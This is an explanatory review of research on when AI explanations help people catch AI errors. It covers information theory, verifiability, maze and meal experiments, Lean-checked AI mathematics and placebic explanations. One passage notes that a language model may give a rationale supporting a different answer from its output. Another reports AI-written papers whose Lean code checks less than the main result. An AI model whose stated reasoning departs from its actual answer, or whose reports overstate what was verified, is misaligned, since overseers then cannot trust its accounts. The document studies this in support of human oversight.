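Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited agent who could benefit from an explanation. A misinformed agent takes in only a blurred version of the evidence, such as a tired radiologist who overlooks a faint bright patch. The system computes its heatmap from the full scan, so she can learn something new from it. The heatmap helps if she can use it with less effort than it would take to get the same information from the scan.

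A misoptimising agent has accurate beliefs but does not reliably choose the best action, perhaps because they lack time. An explanation can help this agent estimate whether the AI is right about the case, and so how much weight to give its prediction. For instance, a loan officer might compare the main factors in the explanation with the ones she expects to matter, and follow the AI more readily when they match.

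Guo and colleagues also consider an uninformed agent, who does not know how files or predictions relate to outcomes and so has no grounds for judging either the prediction or the explanation. To help this agent, the explanation would have to include an explicit statement of how likely the prediction is to be correct.

This argument shows how an explanation could help, but it doesn't show that real explanations do. It assumes that people interpret explanations correctly, when they may mistake a fluent explanation for evidence.

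Guo and colleagues applied their framework to two earlier experiments. In Bansal and colleagues' review-sorting tasks, nearly all the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's own judgments contained, so the framework would have predicted no gain in accuracy. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people's unaided judgments captured only about a fifth of the available information. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI's prediction raised accuracy by 10 points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the confidence intervals overlap. Random highlights cannot show which reviews are fake, so most of the gain probably came from something else, such as a greater readiness to follow the AI.

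A better test varies what people lack. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), 421 people estimated house prices from six features, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's. The researchers relabelled two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so participants could see the numbers but not interpret them. One AI used all six features, and another used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers made the two AIs about equally accurate.

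With the six-feature AI, people who saw only its estimate reduced their average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding SHAP scores made no real difference (5.88). A third group saw SHAP scores with highlights on the features through which the AI's estimate supplied information that people's own guesses tended to miss, and reduced their error by 6.94 points. The researchers had identified these features from an earlier group's guesses. With the four-feature AI, which had less information to add, the same kind of highlighting reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than the average reduction for that AI across all three versions.

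This supports the first premise, since the explanation helped most when it pointed to something people lacked. But the researchers built that gap into the task, so the result does not show how often real AI tools offer such an advantage. Average error also falls whenever people move towards a better estimate, so the experiment does not show that anyone got better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Guo, Wu and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions contained about 65 percent of the available information, people's own judgments about 15 percent, and their judgments with the AI's help about 30 percent. People relied less on flickering faces than the AI did, so an explanation that drew attention to flicker would at least point them to evidence they underused.

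### What the user must know about the task

An explanation that points to a flickering face doesn't help someone who doesn't know that flicker suggests a fake. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) distinguish three things a user might know about: the task boundary, the model boundary and model error. The task boundary divides cases by their correct answer, for instance applicants who would repay from applicants who would default. The model boundary divides them by the model's answer, and model error is where the two answers differ. To decide whether to accept an output, a user needs to know about the task boundary or model error, because knowing the model boundary only helps her predict what the model will do.

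Most explanation methods, including LIME and counterfactuals, use only the model and the case, not the correct answer. Chen and colleagues prove that such explanations can help a person predict the model's answer when it is hidden. They also prove that if she can already see the model's answer, the explanations cannot improve her understanding of the task boundary or of model error unless she has intuitions about the task.

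They use "intuitions" to mean any knowledge or beliefs, right or wrong, that are relevant to the task, such as where the prostate lies and that a dark area on the scan may be a tumour. General abilities, such as telling colours apart, do not count.

The argument for the second theorem starts from the fact that the explanation depends only on the case and the model, so once these are fixed, it does not vary with the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also assume that the model's answer is the best anyone could extract from the model, so the explanation cannot contain a better one. A person with no knowledge of her own has nothing to compare the explanation with, and her best policy is to accept every answer. She and the AI together can therefore never outperform the AI alone.

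Their example is an alien who sorts articles by topic without knowing any human language. If the model highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category, but not whether the article is about sport.

The assumption about the model's best answer is strong. Some models are less confident when they are wrong, and an explanation that revealed this low confidence could help even the alien identify doubtful answers and refer them to someone else, though the alien could not correct them. A language model may also write a rationale whose facts support a different answer from the one it gives. The explanation then supports a better answer than the output, but only a reader who understands the facts will notice.

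Chen and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can expose an error to someone with relevant intuitions. It may show that the model used something irrelevant, or that it used a relevant fact in the wrong direction, for example by treating more education as a sign that a defendant will reoffend. Without the explanation, the user would have had no chance to apply what she knew.

These intuitions can also mislead. In a set of real and fake reviews of Chicago hotels, a model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign that a review was fake. People who invent a review tend to leave out specific details such as the street or neighbourhood, so a general mention of the city was informative in this dataset. Most readers would call the word irrelevant and suspect a mistake. If they relied on that intuition, they might reject a correct answer instead of working out the reason and learning something about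 fake reviews.

### An experiment with hidden labels

To see how people use explanations when they lack intuitions, Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people online to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each of the eight profiles showed an age, a level of education, and a prediction, with a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more. The researchers invented the predictions and highlights instead of using a real AI. For 106 participants, they replaced the labels with "feature A" and "feature B" and the values with numbers between 0 and 1, which removed most of what those participants could know about the task.

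Participants who could not see the labels agreed with the predictions 70.64 percent of the time, compared with 54.32 percent for those who could. This fits the idea that people follow the AI when they have nothing to judge it by. The result deserves some caution because a table in the paper's appendix gives much lower figures for the hidden-label group, averaging about 45 percent. Every participant saw explanations, so the comparison shows the effect of removing knowledge, not of explanations.

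A second comparison better isolates the effect of the explanation. It covers the 70 participants with readable labels who believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more. Every profile described either a young person with a master's degree or a middle-aged person with a middle-school education, so one feature always implied a higher income and the other a lower one.

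| Prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the person's education | Education | 90.71% |
| Fits the person's education | Age | 83.57% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Age | 25.00% |
| Contradicts the person's education | Education | 22.14% |

In the first two rows the predictions are the same, so the 7-point difference comes from the highlight (p = 0.017). Participants were less willing to accept a plausible prediction when the reason for it looked wrong. The plausibility of the prediction mattered far more, changing agreement by around 60 points or more. The experiment shows that people compare explanations with what they believe. Because Chen and colleagues measured agreement and not accuracy, it does not show that this makes people better at recognising errors. They acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems.

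### Limited enough to gain and informed enough to use it

An explanation can help someone judge an AI's output only if they would misjudge the output without it and know enough to see what the explanation implies. Chen and colleagues note that people who sort articles by topic usually know the right answer, so they can see at once whether the AI is right. An explanation may help a developer find out why the model failed on an article, but it cannot improve the judgment of people who already know the article's topic.

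A user can meet both conditions if what she lacks is different from what she needs to use the explanation. An emergency doctor in a hurry may overlook a bright area on a CT scan but know what fresh blood looks like. A loan officer may not know that an applicant missed two payments but understand what missed payments mean. So a user who overlooked something or lacked information may still be able to use an explanation. Missing expertise is the hard case, because interpreting the explanation can take the same knowledge as judging the output.

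*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) provides some evidence for this pattern. In the study, people judged an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Those who thought they might solve a problem with more time judged correctly 61.0 percent of the time when they saw a rationale arguing for the answer, against 47.4 percent when they saw the answer alone. The difference was smaller among people who said they could not solve the problem (51.2 against 46.7 percent), and people who said they knew the answer did slightly worse with the rationale (76.9 against 80.0 percent). The groups were small, though, and reasoning traces helped people who said they could not solve a problem almost as much as those who thought they might.

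### Explanations that bring in new facts

Both theoretical results concern explanations that draw only on the case and the model. But many explanations give the user facts she did not have, and the results apply to these differently.

| What the explanation contains | Can it be new to the ideal agent? | What a real user must know to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for facts already in the file | No | Which facts should matter, and in which direction |
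| A fact about the applicant that only the model saw | Yes | How such a fact bears on repayment |
| General knowledge from a language model | No | Whether it is true and applies to the case |
| A passage from a source outside the file | Yes | Whether the source is reliable and supports the answer |

Proposition 1 assumes that the agent can see the model's inputs. If a credit model used account records that the loan officer had never seen, an explanation that mentioned two missed payments would help even a perfect reasoner.

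General knowledge is a less obvious case. Suppose a language model explains how to tell fresh blood from a calcium deposit on a CT scan. An emergency doctor might learn exactly what she needed, but the ideal agent learns nothing, because it already knows how every possible scan relates to every diagnosis. Proposition 1 remains true only because Guo and colleagues define the agent as having this knowledge.

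Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition of information that fits real users better, because it depends on what an observer is able to do with a signal. They write V for the set of prediction methods available to the observer. The usable information that X provides about Y is:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H is the observer's remaining uncertainty about Y when she uses the best method in V. If V includes every possible method, this reduces to Claude Shannon's standard measure of information. If an encrypted message reveals whether an enemy will attack, and the odds are even, an observer with unlimited computing power can get one bit from it, which settles the question. An ordinary reader gets nothing from the encrypted text and one bit from the decrypted text. Decryption adds no information in Shannon's sense, but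 it makes the information usable. A good explanation can do the same for a scan or a long loan file. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this approach by distinguishing between structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn and content that looks random to that observer.

Xu and colleagues assume that an observer can always ignore a signal, so their measure of usable information can never be negative. This assumption makes the measure overstate the value of explanations, since a person who has read a persuasive argument for a wrong answer can't always disregard it.

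New information can also support a wrong answer. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) presents a score for how much a rationale adds to a restatement of the question and answer. A rationale adds nothing if, for example, a system asked where to keep mushrooms fresh answers "refrigerator" and explains that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. The researchers train one model to predict the answer from such a restatement and another to predict it from the restatement and the rationale together. If the first gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the score is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. An empty rationale scores around zero, and one that fails to support the answer scores below zero. But a rationale for a wrong answer can score above zero if it supplies new reasons for that answer. The score therefore measures how much an explanation adds to the case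 for an answer, while the second premise requires something that would look different if the answer were wrong.

Bayes' rule gives a precise version of that requirement:

Odds that the output is right, after the explanation = odds before × (probability of this explanation if the output is right ÷ probability of it if the output is wrong)

In an invented example, an AI is right 80 percent of the time, so the odds that an answer is right are 4 to 1 before the user sees an explanation. The AI searches for a passage to support each answer and finds one that looks relevant for 95 percent of its right answers and 60 percent of its wrong ones. For a user who can tell only that the passage looks relevant, finding one raises the odds to about 6 to 1. A more knowledgeable user can tell whether the passage really supports the answer, and finds that it does for 90 percent of right answers and 10 percent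 of wrong ones. For her, the odds rise to 36 to 1 if the passage supports the answer and fall below 1 to 2 if it doesn't, in which case she should reject the answer. The same passage can therefore be weak evidence for one user and strong evidence for another.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants checked the AI's explanations against the source evidence, and some reported finding errors in its reasoning that way. The knowledgeable user's advantage depends on reading the passage closely, and she has little reason to do that if it takes as much work as answering the question herself.

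## When checking an explanation is easier than solving the problem

The third premise is that checking an explanation is easier than solving the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) builds a theory around this premise, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the AI's answer. On this view, it hardly matters for a single decision whether the explanation is faithful to the model's computation.

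### Certificates

Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to certificates, an idea from theoretical computer science. Suppose someone wants to colour the 20 points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible colourings. Good methods avoid trying them all, but a person working by hand may still face a long search. If an AI claims that the graph can be coloured this way and shows her a colouring, she only has to check that the two ends of each line differ, which takes 40 checks for a graph with 40 lines. The colouring is a certificate, and she can check it without knowing how the AI found it.

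The same is true when an AI says a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit and highlights it. The user can follow the line, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI is right. Without the highlighted path, she would have to solve the maze herself or take the AI's word for it.

Suppose an AI predicts that a defendant will reoffend and shows that his age and earlier arrests weighed most heavily. The user can confirm his age and count the arrests, but she still doesn't know whether he will reoffend. Feature weights can occasionally expose a bad mistake, as when a lung cancer classifier highlights something outside the lung. Fok and Weld think this rarely helps, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons, so nothing looks wrong. They also point out that an answer can be right even when the reason for it is bad, so a user who spots a bad reason still has to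 solve the problem from scratch.

The same type of explanation can work for one task and fail for another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer without reading further. If it calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader may miss that the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible.

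When users can verify answers perfectly, even a poor AI is useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 10 percent of the time. A person who is right 80 percent of the time on her own would accept the AI's answer when it was right and otherwise use her own, which would raise her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. A person who is right 50 percent of the time on her own would reach 55 percent. The weaker person gains more, provided she can recognise a correct label she would not have thought of.

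People seem able to check each other's answers this way. Fok and Weld cite research by the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis, who found in 1986 that a group solving mathematical problems needed only one member with the right answer, as long as that member could show the others it was right.

### Fok and Weld's table of studies

To support the theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier experiments. For each one, they mark whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either did alone.

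| Enabled verification | Complementary performance | Comparisons | Examples of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 | Reoffending, income, fake reviews, sepsis treatment |
| No | Unclear | 3 | Review sentiment, logic questions, image classification |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | Trivia, questions about Wikipedia, mazes |

In the three unclear cases, people and AI together did better than either alone, but that was also true when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Two of the three cases are from Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

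The theory fits the results perfectly, which is a reason for caution. Fok and Weld don't describe a way to classify the explanations without knowing the experiments' results. They argue that verifiability is a matter of degree, but the table classifies each explanation only as verifiable or not, and some of the entries could be disputed. For example, they mark rationales for multiple-choice questions about long documents as unverifiable in a study by Parrish and colleagues, where people did not benefit. They mark interactive rationales for a similar task as verifiable in a study by Bowman and colleagues, where people did benefit. Being able to ask the AI questions may justify the difference, but Fok and Weld might have classified the rationales differently if the results had been reversed.

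Complementary performance is also a stricter test than the assumption requires, since people can catch some of an AI's errors without outperforming it. The theory is therefore consistent with the literature in the table, but the table is weak evidence that verifiability caused the successes. An experiment that changes only how much effort checking takes would provide better evidence.

### Five maze experiments

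Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this kind in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They treat overreliance as partly a choice between three options: accepting the AI's answer with almost no effort, doing the task alone, or checking the answer. A person tends to choose the option that offers the most benefit for the effort. An explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking easy enough to be a worthwhile alternative to simply accepting the answer.

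A simple formula, which is not theirs, captures the trade-off. Let p be the probability that the AI is right, b the value of a correct answer to the user, and c the cost of checking. If checking reveals every error and the user can then easily correct it, checking is worthwhile when:

c < (1 − p) × b

If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and people earn a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer, checking is worth at most 10 cents of effort. With a one-cent bonus, it is worth at most 0.2 cents. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, checking is worth at most 0.5 cents, even with the 50-cent bonus. So as an AI improves, its explanations have to become easier to check if people are to keep checking them.

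In the experiments, online participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80 percent of the time. In some conditions it also showed its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The five studies had 731 participants in total, some of whom count towards more than one study.

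| What varied | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | Highlighted paths reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50), with no clear effect in the smaller ones (10 × 10 and 25 × 25) |
| Format of the path | 340 | People overrelied more with written directions than with highlights |
| Visibility of the error | 286 | Overreliance fell to 0 percent when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
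| Payment | 114 | People overrelied less for a 50-cent bonus than for a one-cent bonus |
| Price of an explanation | 76 | People gave up more pay for highlights when the maze was harder, and more for highlights than for written directions |

The comparison between highlighted and written paths is the most direct test of the third premise. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contain the same information as a highlighted line, but the reader has to trace each step through the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in overreliance between people who had the written directions and people who had only the AI's suggestion. Ease of checking seems to have mattered more than the information in the explanation.

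In the largest mazes, highlights also made people's final answers more accurate. This result came from an exploratory analysis, but it suggests that the highlights did more than make people suspicious of every suggestion.

The result of 0 percent has two limitations. Only 15 people saw the version with the blue path. Also, software that can change the colour where a path crosses a wall has already detected the error, so it could have withdrawn the suggestion instead of leaving the user to notice.

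The maze task also makes explanations unusually easy to check. Anyone can see a wall, and every wrong answer came with an explanation that exposed the error. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that methods such as SHAP give users only a rough idea of what influenced an answer and don't necessarily show whether it is true. Making a SHAP chart easier to read would save the reader effort but still wouldn't prove that the answer is correct.

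### Mathematics that people can check

Mathematics done with AI in 2026 provides the clearest real case of answers that are hard to find but easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use only addition and multiplication to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that the map can be reversed if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample he had found with the company's model Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

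The counterexample is a map on lists of three numbers, (x, y, z). Terence Tao writes it out in three lines in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed. Two of these points are (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). The third number in the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. The first point gives 0, and the second gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. A reader can check the other two numbers with the same kind of arithmetic, and the determinant with some calculus.

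Finding the map was much harder. For a map of this degree, 1,329 coefficients in the determinant could be non-zero, and all of them have to be zero. Tao considers it highly unlikely that a brute-force search would have found such a map.

Mathematicians could verify the counterexample, and so know that the conjecture is false, before they understood why it works. Tao gives a geometric explanation that people worked out afterwards, but says he still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) explains which terms appear in the formulas but leaves their coefficients as an open problem.

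Most new theorems have no such short check, because the proof may run to many pages that only a few specialists can follow. A proof assistant can do much of the checking. The most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes as a programming language for writing precise definitions, statements and proofs. Lean checks every step of the proof, but the reader still has to judge whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and make the human responsible for it.

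A programmer who wants to prove that a sorting program works might prove only that its output is always in order. A program that always returned an empty list would also meet that condition. The proof would be correct but would prove the wrong statement. The university lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* therefore treats translating a theorem's statement and translating its proof as separate tasks. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom Math's AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it, so its users need to check that the translation matches the original problem.

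The gap between statement and intention occurs in practice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, advises readers to run certain tests before relying on AI-generated Lean code, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. In a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), Xena counts around 38 of 290 theorems whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said the code covered every main result, and a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem of every paper with Lean code would have been wrong about these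 papers.

A more recent example is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, roughly the claim that any space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted OpenAI's proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. In its six papers, dated 4 December, OpenAI also argues that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but the Lean check covers only the one.

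Machine checking makes up for a reader's lack of time and attention, and for much of the expertise needed to follow the proof, but the reader still needs expertise to understand the statement being proved. Mathematicians who verify their own papers, as Taylor describes, are well placed to check the statement because they already know what they meant to prove. Someone outside the field may be unable to tell whether the statement is Lech's conjecture or a corollary.

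### Conditions for verifying without seeing inside the model

Most people who use a language model have no proof assistant for their problem and must do the checking themselves. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person can safely accept a model's claim by checking selected details, without knowing how the model produced it. They build on interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Their guarantees depend on five conditions:

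- The claim is definitely true or false, and it stays the same throughout the review.
- Each check has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability.
- When the claim is true, the model supplies the evidence needed for each check with at least a known probability.
- The person has time for enough checks.

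Suppose that a check, done correctly, lets a false claim pass with probability at most q, and that the person does it correctly with probability at least c. Then:

Chance that a false claim passes one check ≤ 1 − c(1 − q)

The person multiplies these limits together as she completes each check. She rejects the claim at the first failed check, and accepts it once the product is as low as the risk of error she is willing to take. Each extra check makes her less likely to accept a false claim, but also more likely to reject a true one, because the model may cite the wrong record or she may misread the right one.

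Zhang and colleagues apply this to a model that gives a table of numbers, C, as the product of two 20 × 20 tables, A and B. Repeating the multiplication takes 15,600 additions and multiplications. The person can instead pick a random column of zeros and ones, t, and compare A(Bt) with Ct, which takes 2,340. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time. With five such checks, the person would accept a wrong C at most 3.3 percent of the time and a right one at least 91.1 percent of the time. A person who redid the whole multiplication would accept a wrong C up to 6.2 percent of the time, because the longer task leaves more room for human error. These percentages depend on assumptions about how reliably people work. With half the assumed mental load, redoing the multiplication would also meet the 5 percent target that Zhang and colleagues set.

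The method works badly for a conference timetable with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. If the timetable breaks only one requirement, a random check has a 1 percent chance of selecting it. An organiser who carries out each check correctly 90 percent of the time would need 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty timetable to 5 percent, but in the example she has time for 20. The random column works much better for the tables because any wrong number in C is likely to affect the result, whereas a clash between two sessions shows up only when the organiser checks that pair. A language model's long report may be more like the timetable than the tables, since one false sentence often doesn't affect the others.

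Zhang and colleagues ran simulations instead of testing the method on people. They had one language model question another without prescribed checks, and counted how often the questioner accepted the other's first answer unchanged. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 66.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 14.9 percent of its wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder, Haiku accepted 25.0 percent of the right answers and 32.1 percent of the wrong ones. Asking questions did not help the weaker model tell right answers from wrong ones on the harder test.

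### What a check can leave open

Many certificates work in only one direction. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that hits a wall does not prove that there is none. Similarly, a counterexample can refute a conjecture only in the cases where it applies. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used the proof assistant Isabelle to confirm that the conjecture fails in every dimension from three upwards. They state that their result does not cover two dimensions.

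When the CT tool reports a bleed and highlights the spot, the doctor can look there. If it reports no bleed, there is no spot to highlight, and she can confirm the answer only by reading the whole scan. The explanation therefore helps least with a missed bleed, the error that can kill the patient.

An explanation can also make an answer easier to check, even if the user can't check it fully. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90 percent of a path through a maze would still save enough work to be useful. They are less hopeful about a maze with three exits where the user must decide which exit has the shortest route. They suggest that showing the route to one exit would not help much, but showing the shortest route to all three would. The user could then check that the three routes were legal and compare their lengths, but would still have to trust the AI that no shorter routes existed.

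For some decisions, nobody can know the right answer when they have to decide. Fok and Weld include predictions of reoffending and decisions on loan applications among these. Even if two loan applicants have identical files, one may repay and the other default. An explanation can cite two missed payments, which the loan officer can confirm in the bank's records, but this does not verify that the applicant will default. The bank can test the model's estimates of risk. If the model gives many applicants a 34 percent chance of default, about 34 in every 100 of them should default. Testing that requires the outcomes of many past loans, which an explanation of one application does not contain.

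## Whether people examine the explanations they are given

The fourth premise assumes that people check the explanations they are given. Even an explanation that takes seconds to check won't reveal an AI's mistake if the user doesn't check it. Researchers have two main accounts of why people skip this step. In the first, people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent and pay little attention to its content. In the second, they notice that reading it would take effort and decide that the effort isn't worthwhile. Designers might need to interrupt people so that they think if the first account is right, or make checking easier and more rewarding if the second is.

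### Explanations as a sign of competence

The first account comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that designers assume people will think deliberately about every explanation. Because deliberate thinking is tiring, people instead rely on a general impression of how good the AI is. A loan officer who sees a neat list of reasons beside every recommendation may conclude that the system is thorough and stop reading the lists.

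Fast thinking is sometimes appropriate. An experienced radiologist may recognise a bleed at a glance, and Buçinca and colleagues count this kind of pattern recognition as part of expertise. Fast thinking becomes a problem when someone relies on a general impression of the AI in a case where the AI is wrong.

Researchers can test this account by giving people explanations that have the form of a reason but contain no information. Psychologists call these placebic explanations. If people respond only to the presence of a reason, an empty one should work as well as a real one.

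### The copier study and its replication

The idea goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). In its best-known experiment, a researcher approached 120 people who were about to use a library's copying machine and asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The researcher gave some people no reason, others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), and others a real one ("because I'm in a rush").

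| People who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

When the request was for 5 pages, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. When it was for 20 pages, only the real reason helped. So even the original study suggests that people attend to the content of a reason when agreeing would inconvenience them. The groups were small, with about 15 people in each of the 5-page conditions.

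The result has not replicated well. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated the procedure at copying machines with different reasons. In the first study, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the researcher gave a reason within their control, such as not wanting to wait, than when the reason was outside it, such as feeling ill. People who ignored the content of reasons would not have made that distinction. Two more studies used Langer's own wordings, among others, and did not reproduce the original pattern. The original study is still far better known than these replications. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, found 1,514 citations of it, including recent ones in applied journals that mention the result without scepticism.

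### Empty explanations from an AI

The copier study is therefore a weak basis for claims about AI, but Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested placebic explanations directly in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app only simulated its recommendations. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm", and ten saw real ones that described the calculation and gave the system's certainty.

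Two of the ten people who got no explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who got placebic explanations and all ten who got real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did.

Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and did not test whether these figures could be due to chance. The placebic explanations also weren't quite empty. One told users that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. This gives no real reason, but it does make a claim about the outcome, and the four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother. The study shows that weak explanations may raise trust, but it doesn't show that they make people accept errors, because the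 salad wasn't clearly a wrong answer.

Other experiments found that people do react to what explanations contain. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), participants used an image classifier whose explanations either made sense to a human or did not. Those who saw the less meaningful explanations noticed that they were poor, and underestimated the classifier's accuracy as a result. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), participants guessed whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. These participants followed the AI less often than those who saw no explanation, which suggests that the mere presence of a reason is not enough to persuade people.

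### Trust and responsibility

An explanation could also make people less careful. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, argue that a user who understands how an AI reached its answer may come to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result. Both beliefs would give the user less reason to check the next answer.

The researchers had 200 people judge whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The AI's classifications were 98 percent accurate on test data, so the researchers altered some of the inputs to make it make errors that people could notice. About half the participants also saw SHAP scores for the features of each car. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct first answer to follow wrong advice, and from a wrong first answer to follow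 correct advice. Participants then answered a questionnaire about how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how much responsibility it bore.

Matschak and colleagues fitted a statistical model that splits the link between perceived transparency and switching to wrong advice into three routes.

| Route | Estimated effect on switching to wrong advice |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
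| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the AI more transparent followed less of its wrong advice, as designers of explanations hope. But the indirect effects through trust and responsibility more than cancelled this out, so overall these people followed more wrong advice. The total effect on switching to correct advice was almost the same (+0.174), so they seem to have been more willing to accept advice in general, not better at telling correct advice from wrong.

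The evidence for these routes is much weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison. Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations but not people's trust or sense of responsibility, which they measured after the twelve tasks. People who had often followed the AI might have said they trusted it in order to justify following it. Showing explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly, by 0.192. Multiplying this by the total effect of 0.173 implies that showing explanations increased switching to wrong advice by only about 0.03 through these routes.

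### Cognitive forcing

If people skip explanations out of habit, an interface that interrupts the habit should help. Buçinca and colleagues call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. Their experiment used data from 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour.

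A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested four replacements, with the estimated reduction in carbohydrate and similarity in flavour for each. It correctly identified the main source of carbohydrate in 75 percent of the meals and left it off the list in the rest. Users could find these errors by comparing the list with the photograph, for example by noticing rice on the plate that the list did not mention. Because the explanation was fairly easy to check, the experiment is a good test of whether people examine the explanations they are given.

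Two designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, one of them with a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs delayed them:

- On demand: the user had to click a button to see the suggestion and explanation.
- Update: the user answered first, then saw the suggestion and explanation and could change the answer.
- Wait: the user saw a message for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image.

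Each participant worked with two designs, and for some participants one of the two had no AI. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the three forcing designs together and found no significant differences among them.

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Immediate explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
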